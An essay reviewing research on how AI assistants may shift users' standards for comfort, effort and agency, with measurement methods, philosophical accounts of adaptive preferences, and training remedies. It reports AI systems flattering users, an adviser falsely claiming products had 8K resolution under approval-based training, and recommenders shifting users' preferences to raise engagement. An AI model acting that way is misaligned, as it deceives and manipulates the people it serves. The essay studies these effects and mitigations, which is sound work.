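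The most useful finding may be that some people described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would otherwise have asked an AI. These descriptions appeared in 7.7% of the longer-break group's comments. A user who gets a good recipe from ChatGPT rates it highly and has no occasion to report that she didn't call her mother. A better rating form would not help, because she may not know that she would otherwise have called.

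A break from AI could also let a changed standard return to where it was, but the trial cannot show that this happened. People who socialise more may be less lonely for that reason alone. An exploratory analysis linked the fall in loneliness both to more time spent socialising and to greater satisfaction with it, and only the second would suggest a change of standard. The follow-up results fit a changed standard less well. If a = 0.05 and people used AI once a day after the break, about half of any change in their standard should have disappeared in two weeks, yet the estimated effect on loneliness did not shrink. New habits or revived friendships would explain this more easily, though the estimates are too imprecise to confirm it.

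Loneliness is itself open to response shift. People answering a loneliness scale rate how often they feel short of company, and they decide for themselves how much company is enough and what "often" means. After two weeks without instant replies, someone might need less attention to feel that she has enough. She would then really be less lonely, although nobody had treated her any better. Or she might feel the same as before but answer "rarely" instead of "sometimes". Two weeks of good company could instead raise her idea of how much company a person should have, and the trial would then understate the benefit.

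Participants' reports of how many people they met each day also rose relative to the other group's. A changed standard is less likely to affect a count than a rating of a feeling, so response shift is unlikely to explain the whole result. But reports of behaviour can also be inaccurate. At the follow-up, the longer-break group reported using AI much less than the other group did, but the usage records that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference. People may like to think they use less of something when researchers have just paid them to give it up. The records came from a smaller group, so they might also have missed a real difference.

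### Compared with what?

Any claim about how an assistant affects people needs a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Ben Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the choice of comparison can determine whether the effect looks good or bad. In one experiment he describes, people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3 (a very old model), talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube, or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount with GPT-3 and with the stranger, and did not fall in the other two groups. GPT-3 looks helpful compared with YouTube, but no better than a stranger. It might have looked harmful compared with an evening with friends, which the experiment did not include.

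The main studies of moved standards make different comparisons too, so their results do not add up to a single effect of AI.

| Study | Comparison | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three-week study | A less affirming AI | The effect of affirmation |
| Rani and colleagues | The same people in week 0 | Change over a month, from any cause |
| Zhao and colleagues | Regular users who stopped for only one day | The effect of stopping |

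Giving up an assistant for two weeks does not necessarily undo the effects of using it for two years, because the user may have lost touch with the people she used to ask. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, loneliness fell more among people who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer, while hours of daily use made no difference. Long-standing users may have had more to regain, but they were not randomly assigned to start early, so they may differ from newer users in other ways.

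When a system changes users' standards, they become poor judges of how they would fare without it. When the woman decides whether the assistant is good for her, she compares it with her idea of an evening on the telephone with a friend, and her months with the assistant may have changed that idea. The alternatives can also change. Tappin points out that if everyone uses chatbots, the friend she would have called may be busy with one.

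The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques that lead people to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken" and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. According to Tappin, neither the Act nor its guidelines specify whether "otherwise" means no AI, a different version of the same AI, or whatever else the person might have consulted. A court could ask the user what she would have done, but her answer would be least reliable when the system had changed her standards.

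### Ways of detecting a moved standard

Health researchers have worked on this problem for decades. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021) compared 11 methods and concluded that none is best. All of them rely on assumptions, and reported change can differ from true change for reasons other than a changed standard.

The oldest of these methods is the **then-test**, which George Howard and his co-authors proposed in 1979. After a treatment or a course, people rate how they are now and re-rate how they were at the start. Both ratings should use their current standard, so the difference between them should give the true change. Subtracting the new rating of the starting state from the original one gives the change in the standard.

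*Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* illustrates this with an invented patient named Bill, who decides after treatment that he should have rated his earlier pain a 6 instead of an 8. *How peoples' ratings of dental implant treatment change over time?* reports a real case with 98 patients, using a scale on which lower scores mean fewer problems. *A technical curriculum on language-oriented artificial intelligence in translation and specialised communication* (2026) provides an AI example, in which participants rated their own technical knowledge.

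| | Before | After | "Before", rated afterwards | Reported change | Adjusted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill's pain | 8 | 5 | 6 | −3 | −1 |
| Dental problems | 36.4 | 12.7 | 32.4 | −23.7 | −19.7 |
| Knowledge of language AI | 3.72 | 6.76 | 2.93 | +3.04 | +3.83 |

People on the course apparently learned how much there was to know and then rated their earlier selves lower. The dental patients' shift of 4 points was small compared with their improvement, but it equals about 0.2 standard deviations, twice the effect on loneliness in Zhao and colleagues' trial. A shift of that size in only one of the trial's two groups could have produced or hidden such an effect.

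The then-test is weak because it relies on memory. People often infer what they used to be like from what they are like now and how much they think they have changed. A user who believes that an assistant has made her more capable may therefore remember being less capable than she was. In *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, researchers asked patients how they had arrived at each answer. Their reasoning differed more between the two ratings made at the end than between the original "before" and "after" ratings, which undermines the assumption that ratings made on the same day share a standard. A study of knee surgery, *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, adds that there is no valid way to separate a changed standard from faulty recall.

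Published uses of such questions with AI seem to come mainly from teaching. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (2025) describes a university course that collected both the "before" and "after" ratings at the end, so there is no original rating from which to calculate a shift. The closest tool for everyday users is *PAUSE* (2026), a questionnaire for reflecting on one's own reliance on AI. It asks how often people now do things such as drafting personal messages on their own, compared with before they regularly used AI. Its author calls such recall noisy and biased, and keeps these answers out of the main scores. None of the large trials of comfort, effort or agency described earlier reports a then-test.

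**Anchoring vignettes** do not rely on memory. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, describe them as short accounts of hypothetical people that respondents rate. Two tests proposed earlier, the stranger solving a fraction and the man sending an unchanged resignation letter, would work this way. In the invented survey of decisions, users' standard fell by 1.5 points, so they should rate the man with the letter as 1.5 points more in charge than they did before. Subtracting this 1.5 from users' reported change of −0.5 gives the true change, −2.

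The subtraction works only if people understand the story the same way both times and judge themselves as they judge the man in it. Hu and colleagues write that such assumptions often fail. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior*, a study of adults aged 50 and over in Africa and Asia, found that both failed in comparisons between eight countries. *Reporting heterogeneity in the associations between personality and health problems* warns that people who have had a problem may read a story about it differently. Regular AI users might likewise fill in details from their own experience that newcomers would not think of. If users excused in themselves what they criticised in the man, the correction would be too small.

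Behavioural tests measure what people do, such as whether they ring a friend, how many problems they skip, or how accurately they judge headlines without help. The results don't depend on what someone means by "often", but they can have many causes. A woman may ring her friend less because her standard has risen, because she has a new job, or because the friend has moved abroad. Choices can also depend on the standard that researchers want to check, as return visits do.

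Users' ratings can also be compared with other people's reports or outside measurements. In research on sensitive teeth, *Using classification and regression tree modelling to investigate response shift patterns* infers a shift when a patient's ratings disagree with the clinical signs, for example when someone whose teeth no longer react reports more trouble than before. The method treats the clinical result as free of error. Friendship and agency have no clinical test. The user's friends are the obvious people to ask, but they have their own standards, and they may resent the assistant or use one every day themselves.

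Statistical methods for detecting a shift in people's standards look for changes in how answers to different questions relate to one another. Several of these methods assume that the shift affects only a minority of the questions, as Sébille and colleagues explain. If an assistant changed people's standards for every question about other people at once, researchers using these methods could mistake the shift for a real change in people's social lives.

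Researchers could combine methods with different weaknesses. They might repeat Zhao and colleagues' trial, log participants' calls and meetings, and have everyone rate the same recording of a friend's reply before and after the break. If abstaining lets standards for human support return to their earlier, lower level, people who abstained for longer should rate the friend's reply more highly after the break than the others do. If abstaining only frees people to see more of each other, their calls and meetings should increase, but both groups should rate the recording similarly.

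## When a changed standard is a harm and when it is growth

Even a perfect measurement of the woman's standard for human support would not show whether the change was bad for her. Teachers, therapists and friends change people's standards all the time, and if that were wrong in itself, much of education would be wrong too. A good violin teacher leaves a pupil unable to enjoy the playing she was proud of a year earlier. In the trial of depression treatments, psychotherapy shifted patients' standards more than medication did, and few people would criticize psychotherapy for that.

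A better complaint would have to explain two invented cases. In the first, a woman has used her assistant for some months and can no longer bear comfort that comes slowly. She cuts calls short when her friend wanders off into a story, and she has mostly stopped ringing. In the second, Joan's husband reads her messages, keeps her bank card and has twice hit her. For years she thought marriage was roughly like this. Then she began talking to an assistant in the evenings and grew used to speaking without fear of the answer. Now she cannot stand living with him.

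Under the simple rule, the same thing has happened to both. Repeated exposure to considerate replies raised a reference point, so dealing with someone who used to seem normal now feels like a loss. As with Bob and Diana, we can't tell the cases apart from the numbers alone.

### How the preference came about

In *Sour grapes*, Elster objects to the process by which the fox's wants change, because the fox is unaware of it. A Stoic or a Buddhist, however, deliberately trains himself to want only what he can have. Elster calls this character planning and does not object to it.

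Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees that the fox's change is bad but thinks Elster never explains why. Elster says the change undermines autonomy, but his argument is circular because he treats autonomy as whatever remains once the bad processes are removed. The unconscious nature of the process can't be what makes the change bad either, since hunger and tiredness also produce preferences that nobody plans.

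Colburn defines autonomous people as those who decide for themselves what is valuable and live accordingly. They fail to decide for themselves when they are under *covert influence*, meaning that what explains their preference could not explain it if they knew about it. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film and the audience comes out wanting some. Anyone who learns of the trick will either find another reason to want ice cream or disown the craving. Likewise, the fox cannot go on believing that the grapes are sour once he sees that he believes it only because he can't reach them.

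Suppose someone tells the woman that months with something faster have made her friend seem slow. She may agree and still find the friend slow, just as a traveller back from the tropics can find home cold while knowing why. Adaptation can therefore persist after a person learns its cause, and when it does, it is not covert in Colburn's sense. But her explanation for the friend's slowness may be covert. If she avoids the friend because she has decided that the friend is self-absorbed, and would drop that idea on realising that the friend hasn't changed, her reason depends on her not knowing where it came from.

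If leaving seemed impossible and Joan therefore told herself that all husbands behave this way, her old tolerance looks a lot like the fox's reasoning. Her new intolerance passes the test as long as she would stand by it after learning how it arose. But suppose the assistant agreed with every complaint she made, and would have done the same if her husband had been kind. She thinks she finally saw what he was like, but she would have turned against any husband. The influence on her was covert, but her husband is dangerous and she is right to want to leave. A test of origins can therefore count against a change that saves someone. Colburn allows that if a person knowingly lets an expert in covert persuasion influence her, the decision to change is still her own. That might apply to Joan if she had asked the assistant to help her stop making excuses for her husband.

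### What the change does to a life

Sen and Nussbaum look at what a person is actually able to do and be, which they call her capabilities. Nussbaum has a list of central ones, among them bodily integrity and affiliation with others, and thinks that governments should secure them for everyone, including people who have never asked for them. Sen refuses to fix a list in advance and relies on people's reflective scrutiny of what they have reason to value. Jansson (2016), in *Sen’s Perfectionist ‘Reason To Value’*, argues that he cannot avoid perfectionism this way. (Perfectionism is the view that some ways of living are better than others whatever a person happens to want.)

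Joan's case is easy on this approach because she is safer and freer away from her husband, and it doesn't matter how content she used to be. The woman's case is harder than it looks because a capability is a real opportunity, whether or not a person uses it. Someone who fasts by choice, for example, still has enough to eat. As long as the friend would pick up the telephone, the woman has the opportunity for friendship and is declining it. She loses something by this standard only if her friends drift away or she becomes too impatient to keep up a friendship. Either would be serious, and other people could observe it without asking her how satisfied she is.

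The philosopher Serene Khader has a narrower test, developed with deprived people in mind. Roughly, a preference is suspect if it is incompatible with basic flourishing, if it formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and if the person would probably give it up after examining it in better conditions. Joan's old tolerance meets all three conditions. The woman's impatience barely meets the first, since plenty of people live well with few telephone calls. It doesn't clearly meet the second, since a comfortable person with a helpful assistant isn't obviously deprived. It might meet the third, and a break from the assistant could show whether it does. If she enjoyed the calls again after two weeks and was glad of it, that would be some evidence that the impatience had been bad for her.

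*Political efficacy, respect for agency, and adaptive preferences* (2017) compares Khader's perfectionist account with Rosa Terlazzo's autonomy-based theory. If someone freely chooses a life that leaves her isolated, a perfectionist can say that her preference is bad for her, while someone who cares mainly about autonomy may have to accept the preference as her own.

### What the person would say about it

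Another philosopher, Donald Bruckner, thinks his colleagues have been too quick to dismiss adaptive preferences. He thinks many such preferences are rational, and that the test is whether the person would endorse the preference if she reflected on it, even if she never has. Bruckner admits that the notion of reflection needs more work, because people can endorse foolish things on reflection, but requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding.

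The woman passes if she would say, on reflection, that she has better support now and naturally expects more. Joan passes too, but she might also have passed five years ago, when she was putting up with being hit. Colburn discusses a similar example from Marilyn Friedman, in which a wife brought up to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes, and wishes she did not have such disobedient wants. On reflection, she endorses obedience. Yet her reluctance to wash the dishes seems more truly her own, and her wish to be obedient may itself be an adaptation to a society that offers independent women very little.

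In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) want machines to take account of *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film and wish she didn't, or dislike exercise and dislike that about herself. People also have preferences about their future tastes (one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms and would like to like them). Ashton and Franklin use the term *preference-change preferences* for preferences about what may change those tastes. People generally welcome changes that come from learning or experience they have sought out, and resent changes that someone else engineers without their permission.

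If a system could predict how a recommendation would change a user, it could ask for her consent first. Ashton and Franklin compare this proposal to film classification, although a film's rating describes its content and viewers still have to guess how it will affect them. At present, an assistant could hardly give even that much warning. Even the measured effect of three weeks of affirmation was too small to predict much about any one user.

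Suppose the warning were possible. If the woman were told that her friend's calls may come to irritate her, she might decide to use the assistant only for letters, and the warning would have worked. If Joan were told that these conversations may leave her unwilling to live with her husband, she might end them at once, but she would be refusing by the standard she most needs to lose. Ashton and Franklin also concede that a system could change a user's meta-preferences first and then change her preferences with her approval.

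### An adviser that has to choose between selves

An AI system that gives personal advice would have to settle such questions during a conversation. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, imagines an adviser that keeps two models of its user, one of the person she is and one of the person she wants to be, and gives the advice most likely to narrow the gap. If who she wants to be changes, the adviser can "drop anchor" and keep the values she started with, or "chase the horizon" and follow the values she professes now. Lang calls the difficulty of choosing between them the *Anchoring Problem*.

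Growth is especially hard to tell from harm when a user rejects the adviser's picture of her. The picture may have been wrong all along, she may have changed her mind, or she may be disowning a value she still holds because living up to it is hard. A lapsed vegetarian who says she no longer cares about animals could be sincere or making excuses, and she might use the same words either way.

Lang thinks no fixed policy is adequate and proposes *co-reasoning*, in which the adviser and the user must both give reasons. The adviser can point out that the user said something different in March, but it cannot overrule her. It should ask for more explanation when a change is abrupt, large and poorly motivated than when it is small. If she feels that she is betraying herself, she may be making excuses, whereas if the old value feels foreign to her, the change is probably real. Lang regards such signs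 as fallible, since Huckleberry Finn feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery even though he is right to help him.

Both cases could mislead such an adviser. The woman's impatience grew by a fraction of a point at a time, so no single step was abrupt enough to prompt a question. Once she has adapted, her old patience will feel foreign to her, which the adviser would take as a sign of genuine change. Joan's change of heart may be sudden and large, and leaving may feel like a betrayal of her vows, so the adviser would ask her the harder questions. Under Lang's method, Joan need only explain why her view has changed, and "he hit me" explains it completely. Still, the method suits people who are good at putting their reasons into words, and Lang leaves the problem of users with little insight into themselves to later work.

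The AI adviser may also have caused the change it is examining. Lang worries that a user may accept a false description of herself because the AI seems to know her better than she knows herself, and then gradually change to fit it.

### Who gets to judge the new standard

These problems arise because people judge their standards by those same standards. In the worked example, the woman's reference point rose from 4 to 7.57. If she now asks herself whether she expects too much of people, and judges by what seems normal to her, she is comparing 7.57 with 7.57 and will find nothing wrong. Her earlier self would have thought anyone with that standard impossibly demanding. Trusting her earlier judgment, because the assistant had not yet influenced it, would protect her. But the same rule would keep Joan thinking that wives put up with being hit.

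Appealing to higher-level preferences does not remove the circularity. Ashton and Franklin allow for preferences about meta-preferences, and so on without limit, but whatever changed the lower levels might change the higher ones too. Richard Holton, in his preface to *Sour grapes*, describes the limiting case in which people's preferences adapt so completely that anything we did would satisfy them, and the aim of satisfying them would give us no guidance. Likewise, if people came to endorse whatever they had been through, their endorsement would carry no information.

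Real people are probably some way from that limit. The woman may find her friend slow and still believe that listening to dull stories is part of friendship, or remember that the friend sat up with her all night when her father died. Either gives her grounds to criticise her impatience. Ashton and Franklin say that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change even that. None of the trials of comfort, effort or agency measured whether months with an assistant change only ordinary preferences, as the restaurant does, or meta-preferences too, as the illness might. This may well depend on how much of her life she brings to the assistant, since a person who consults it about everything has fewer convictions that it hasn't influenced.

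**Judging the process** partly avoids the circle. Outsiders can investigate whether training rewarded a system for changing users, or whether the system hid something from them, without relying on any user's standards. But this approach can miss harm that comes from a fair process. An honest assistant that nobody had trained on approval would still answer in seconds, and the woman might still lose patience with her friends.

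**Asking the person at several times** works well when the answers agree. If the woman approves of her new standard while using the assistant, again after a month without it, and again a year later, it's hard to see grounds for calling it a harm. When the answers conflict, someone has to decide which to trust, and going with the most common answer is a poor way to decide. John Stuart Mill suggested comparing pleasures by asking people who know both, which helps a little here. Joan had no recent experience of being treated decently when she said that her marriage was normal, so her later answer should count for more. The woman has known both kinds of comfort, but her memory of the slow kind is fading. The best time to ask her is after a few weeks of ordinary evenings with friends, when her experience of both is recent.

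**Keeping exit easy** would make mistakes easier to undo, since a user could leave and recover her old standard. But a raised standard can itself make leaving harder, as in the worked example, and cancelling a subscription does not bring back friends who have stopped calling. The woman in the example also cannot simply decide to enjoy slow comfort again. Elster describes states that people cannot reach by aiming at them, such as sleep for an insomniac, and patience with a friend may be one of them. She would have to go back to the calls and wait for her patience to return. Easy exit is still worth having, but someone has to check that people really can leave, and their staying is not evidence that they have chosen well.

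### Where the verdicts agree

| Approach | No longer tolerates slow comfort | No longer tolerates an abusive partner |
|---|---|---|
| Origins (Elster, Colburn) | Suspect if her reason would not survive learning its cause | Growth, unless her reason would not survive this either |
| Capabilities (Sen, Nussbaum) | Harm once she loses the real chance of friendship | Growth |
| Flourishing (Khader) | Harm only if it badly damages her life | Growth |
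| Endorsement (Bruckner) | Acceptable if she would endorse it | Acceptable, though her old tolerance might have been too |
| Meta-preferences (Ashton and Franklin) | Depends on whether she wanted to change like this | The same, and she might have refused beforehand |
| Co-reasoning (Lang) | Acceptable if she can account for it | Acceptable if she can account for it |

None of these approaches counts the woman's higher expectations as a harm in themselves. Most would count it as a harm if she lost her friends, told herself she had never liked them much, and would be dismayed to learn how it had happened. She would then be worse off in her capabilities, and her contentment would depend on a story she could not keep believing if she knew its origin. Bruckner could object too, if reflection includes learning where a preference came from.

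There is close to a consensus about Joan, and only procedures that give her earlier self a veto lead to a different verdict. But the case stipulates that her husband is violent. An assistant hears only one side of a marriage, and a user whose standard has risen through its constant agreement may find an ordinary, occasionally tactless husband just as hard to bear. The two changes could feel the same to the user. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, a single sycophantic conversation did not turn participants against the people they complained about, but Joan has had months of such conversations. The difference between Joan and a wife who has merely become intolerant is how the husband behaves, and Joan cannot establish that by reflecting on her own preferences.

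### The charge of paternalism

A contented adult who is told that her contentment is a symptom can reply, with some force, that it is nobody else's business. Nussbaum's list is open to this objection because it includes things that many women have not wanted for themselves. Other philosophers object that people in bad situations often haven't adapted to them and are making the best of poor options. Joan may have hated her marriage from the start and stayed because she had no money of her own. If so, when the assistant told her about a refuge, it changed her options and not her standards, and it would be insulting to say that her preferences had been deformed and that she had only now realized her marriage was bad.

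Calling a change a harm does not give anyone the right to reverse it. A doctor can think that a patient drinks too much without having the right to take away the patient's alcohol. The charge of paternalism is strongest against an adviser that keeps applying Joan's old values and refuses to help her leave, because it would be overriding what she wants now. The charge is much weaker against a developer that stops rewarding a system for changing its users, because this takes no decision away from them.

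An AI adviser can't be completely neutral. Lang points out that there is rarely an unbiased way to present information, and that an adviser with no influence would be useless. He suggests that personalised advisers should influence users sparingly unless they ask for more. He also argues that advertisers, politicians and friends already nudge people constantly, and that many separate advisers are less dangerous than a single central one. Having many advisers is less reassuring, though, if they all come from the same few companies and had similar training.

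Lang also accepts that the adviser's theory of when a change of values is genuine cannot be left to the user. If she could revise that too, the adviser might approve a revision that removed the adviser's grounds for approving it. So the developers have to choose the theory in advance, for people they will never meet. They make such a choice even if they build an assistant that accepts whatever its users now say they want, because that assistant treats every change as genuine.

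## Training and design that protect the user's own standards

Developers face fewer of these choices if their training rewards a system less for changing its users. They could start by changing when users rate advice. A user who rates advice at the end of a conversation has not yet acted on it, so the system can score well by raising her hopes.

### Rating advice after its consequences

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models as shopping advisers. The adviser could see every feature of three products, but the shopper, played by another language model, could not. In ordinary training, the shopper judged the advice immediately. In RLHS, it chose a product, learned from a simulation whether the product met its needs, and only then judged the advice.

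Under ordinary training, satisfaction rose while the purchases got worse. One adviser trained this way claimed that two of three products had 8K resolution, but the adviser trained with hindsight correctly said that none did. The researchers then tested one adviser of each kind with 200 people.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
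| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The adviser gains nothing by exaggerating, because the simulation's errors do not depend on what the adviser told the shopper. The simulation may still predict outcomes badly.

This method protects people's beliefs better than their standards. Whether a product has 8K resolution doesn't depend on what the shopper is used to, but comfort has no such specification. If the woman rates an old reply again after ten sessions, she judges it by a standard the assistant has helped to raise, so a developer might wrongly conclude that the reply was bad. Someone like Bob would approve of the influence in hindsight.

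Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, collected delayed ratings from real users. Their browser extension, BITE, detects conversations on nine topics, including travel, shopping and relationships, and prompts the user to rate each one when it ends. If it later detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation in the user's email, it prompts the user to reconsider the rating. Eight people used it for two weeks and gave second ratings for 71 of 182 conversations. Their trust ratings changed (p = 0.045), mostly downwards. Participants attributed this to checking facts or reconsidering their options, and not only to the passage of time.

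The evidence is weak because there were only eight participants. The form had six rating questions, and if the researchers tested each separately, at least one would reach p < 0.05 by chance about a quarter of the time. The method also needs an event that software can detect, such as a booked flight that produces an email, so it would miss a friend who gradually stops calling.

*Long-term Measurements* (2026) argues that current reinforcement learning for language models ignores preferences that deteriorate over long periods, and proposes measuring such changes and using the results in training as scores or limits. This would be expensive, because researchers need about 390 people for each version of an assistant to reliably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, the size of the effect on social satisfaction in the three-week study of affirmation. A rater, by contrast, can compare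 two replies in a minute. Long-term measurements therefore seem better suited to choosing between finished versions than to scoring single replies.

Training a system on a long-term survey could also give it a new incentive to influence users. If users report how far they make their own decisions, the system could score higher by lowering how much independence they consider normal.

### Penalising shifts in preferences

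A developer can also try to predict how a system would change its users and penalise that change during training. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues worked out a six-step method for this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), before ChatGPT existed.

1. They represent a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, u(t), and each item as another list, x. The item's value to her is u(t)·x, which is high when the two lists point in the same direction.
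2. They learn from old records how preferences move. The records contain what each user saw and chose, but not what she preferred. A neural network reads her history and estimates her next preferences. A fixed formula, the choice model, turns this estimate into a prediction of her next choice, and training adjusts the network towards the choices that users really made.
3. They simulate a recommender that nobody has released yet. It offers a list of items, the choice model picks one, the program adds that choice to the user's history, and the network estimates her preferences again. Repeating this many times gives a forecast of where her preferences would go.
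4. They estimate how her preferences would have moved without the system. Since they have no records of users without a recommender, they run the same simulation with one that shows random items, and call the result *natural preference shifts*.
5. They value each item she would choose under the new recommender twice, first by the preferences she would then have and then by her natural ones. The gap, added up over time, measures how far the recommender has moved her:

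   D = Σ E[u_new(t)·x(t) − u_natural(t)·x(t)]

6. They train the recommender to choose items that score well by her current preferences, her initial preferences and her natural preferences together:

   u_new(t)·x(t) + ν₁ u(0)·x(t) + ν₂ u_natural(t)·x(t)

   The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the other two judgements count. In the experiments, all three counted equally.

In a simple example of the gap, preferences and items are arrows of length 1. If a recommender turns a user's preferences 90 degrees to match an item, that item is worth 1 to her. Without the recommender's influence, it would have been worth 0 to her, so the gap is 1.

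Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. The table shows the total value of the chosen items over a simulated history.

| Judged by | One step ahead, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

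Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender earned the most engagement by shifting users' preferences towards a single point. The items users chose were worse than nothing when judged by the preferences they would otherwise have had. The penalty corrected this but reduced engagement by about 30%.

A real developer would have to rely on the learned model of users, which was less accurate. It still ranked the recommender with the penalty above the one without, but it scored the unpenalized one at +2.05 by natural preferences, when the true figure was −1.09. So the method may correctly show which of two systems moves users more while making a harmful system look harmless. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation so that the recommender would benefit from manipulating users, and they cannot guarantee that the results would hold for real users.

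The random baseline is hard to adapt to an assistant. Random videos still make up a feed, but a developer can't use random replies to learn what life is like without an assistant. The developer would have to know how the woman's standard would have changed if she had spent those evenings with friends or a book, and it has no records of that. Trials that remove access to assistants could provide some of this information, but only about people who have already used one.

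The penalty also applies whether a change is good or bad, so a system that helped Joan see her marriage differently would score worse for it.

### Changing how an assistant replies

Training against a particular style of reply is simpler, because developers can see the style in the text. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists penalties introduced one after another while training a model for clinical counselling. One is for inflated praise, such as telling people that an ordinary remark shows "exactly the right instinct", and another is for replies that ask two or more separate questions.

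Such a rule is easy to check, but a model can follow it without becoming less agreeable. It can stop calling the woman's ideas wonderful and still take her side against everyone she complains about.

For difficulty, the equivalent change is to offer hints before answers. People who chose to use AI mainly for hints did better afterwards. In a randomised experiment, notes about what people were handing over to the AI reduced their requests for answers. However, neither result shows that hints protect users' standards for effort.

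An assistant could also encourage people to seek support from each other, for example by asking the woman whether she has told her friend about the bad day. The simple rule allows a rough comparison with reducing flattery. If she uses only the assistant, whose comfort is worth 8, her standard eventually reaches 8 and her friend's comfort registers as −3. If she rings her friend every second time, her standard settles around 6.5 and her friend's comfort registers as about −1.5. If the assistant flatters her less and its comfort is worth only 6, her friend's comfort registers as −1 even if she uses the assistant every evening.

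With these invented numbers, reducing flattery helps the friendship slightly more than halving her use of the assistant. But it leaves her with less comfort at two in the morning, when the friend is asleep. Suggestions to ring someone may feel like a rebuff, and they do not help a person who has nobody to ring.

### Published rules for models

Some developers publish documents that set out how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* (2026) is written mainly for Claude. In it, Anthropic warns that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the document, and promises to be open about the gaps, for example in its models' system cards. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, first published in 2024. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a mixture of background values and explicit rules, which the company revises in response to public feedback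 and what it learns about users' preferences and needs.

Revising rules in response to user feedback is sensible, but it has the same weakness as training on users' ratings. If users come to treat constant agreement as normal, their feedback may push the rules towards it. Customisation has a similar problem. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presents customisability as one of the Spec's main commitments. This helps users who want a candid assistant, but it equally helps those who have got used to flattery to keep getting it.

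A published document does not guarantee the behaviour it describes. OpenAI announced a revision of its Model Spec in February 2025, but the GPT-4o update it released in April flattered users.

Rules about reliance are also harder to test than rules about praise, because the right reply depends on the user's history. A request for a complete letter may be harmless from someone who writes ten a day but worrying from someone who used to write her own and has stopped. Tests that use single prompts can't distinguish between these users. Testers would need to follow real users, or simulate weeks of conversation, and check whether the model responds differently as reliance grows. The model can adjust its responses this way only if it has access to earlier conversations.

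### What protection costs a company

*Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimised for well-being, explains why companies may be slow to change. Ratings from single sessions are easy to collect, while long-term outcomes are hard to turn into frequent training signals. Usage-based pricing and retention goals also reward fast, smooth conversations. Users often like these conversations. In the study that offered three unlabelled versions of an AI, more than half of participants chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

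Evidence on what a company would lose is indirect. In the shopping study, immediate ratings were 0.05 points lower for honest advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance with about 100 people per adviser. In the 2022 simulation, engagement with the penalty was 30% lower than with the long-horizon recommender, but only about 8% lower than with the older kind that looks one step ahead. Neither study measured revenue, and the second had no real users.

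The difference may depend on what customers can find out. If an adviser falsely tells a shopper that a television has 8K resolution, she eventually learns that it doesn't and stops trusting the adviser. The woman may never realize that her assistant has made her friend seem dull. A company that protected her standard for friendship would get no credit for it, and could lose her to a competitor with a warmer product. Market pressure is therefore more likely to correct false claims than altered standards.

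### How far ahead users must look

Users can also try to steer a system by engaging only with what they want more of. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how much foresight this takes. In his model, a reflective part of a person decides whether to engage with something, and an impulsive part determines how long she stays. The algorithm maximises the time she spends.

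Suppose soothing conversations keep the woman longest, but candid ones do her more good. If she always accepts both, the algorithm has no reason to offer candour. To change this, she has to refuse soothing conversations, which means giving up some benefit now in return for better conversations later. Let B be the benefit of a candid conversation and S the smaller benefit of a soothing one. Refusing is worthwhile only if

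τ > B / (B − S)

Here τ is her effective horizon, roughly the number of interactions ahead that she takes into account. If she values each interaction at a fraction γ of the one before it, τ = 1/(1 − γ). The formula follows from comparing two plans. If she accepts soothing conversations, she gets S every time. If she refuses the first, she gets nothing now and B every time after that, which is better only if γB > S.

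The condition applies when other users' behaviour makes soothing conversations the default and there are too few people like her to change that default. With enough of them, the algorithm offers candid conversations from the start, and she does not have to make this sacrifice.

Shirali then adds a button that a user can press to show disinterest, at a small cost c to herself. If k is the length of a candid conversation divided by the length of a soothing one, the horizon she needs falls to

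[B − (kS − c)] / (B − S)

The table uses invented values, with B = 10, soothing conversations twice as long as candid ones (k = 0.5), and c = 1.

| Benefit of a soothing conversation | Horizon needed without the button | Horizon needed with the button |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 9.5 | 20 | 12.5 |

The button helps, but users who find soothing conversations nearly as good as candid ones still have to think far ahead. The result is purely theoretical. Shirali assumes that users know what benefits them, that the algorithm knows their strategies, and that users' interests don't change during a session.

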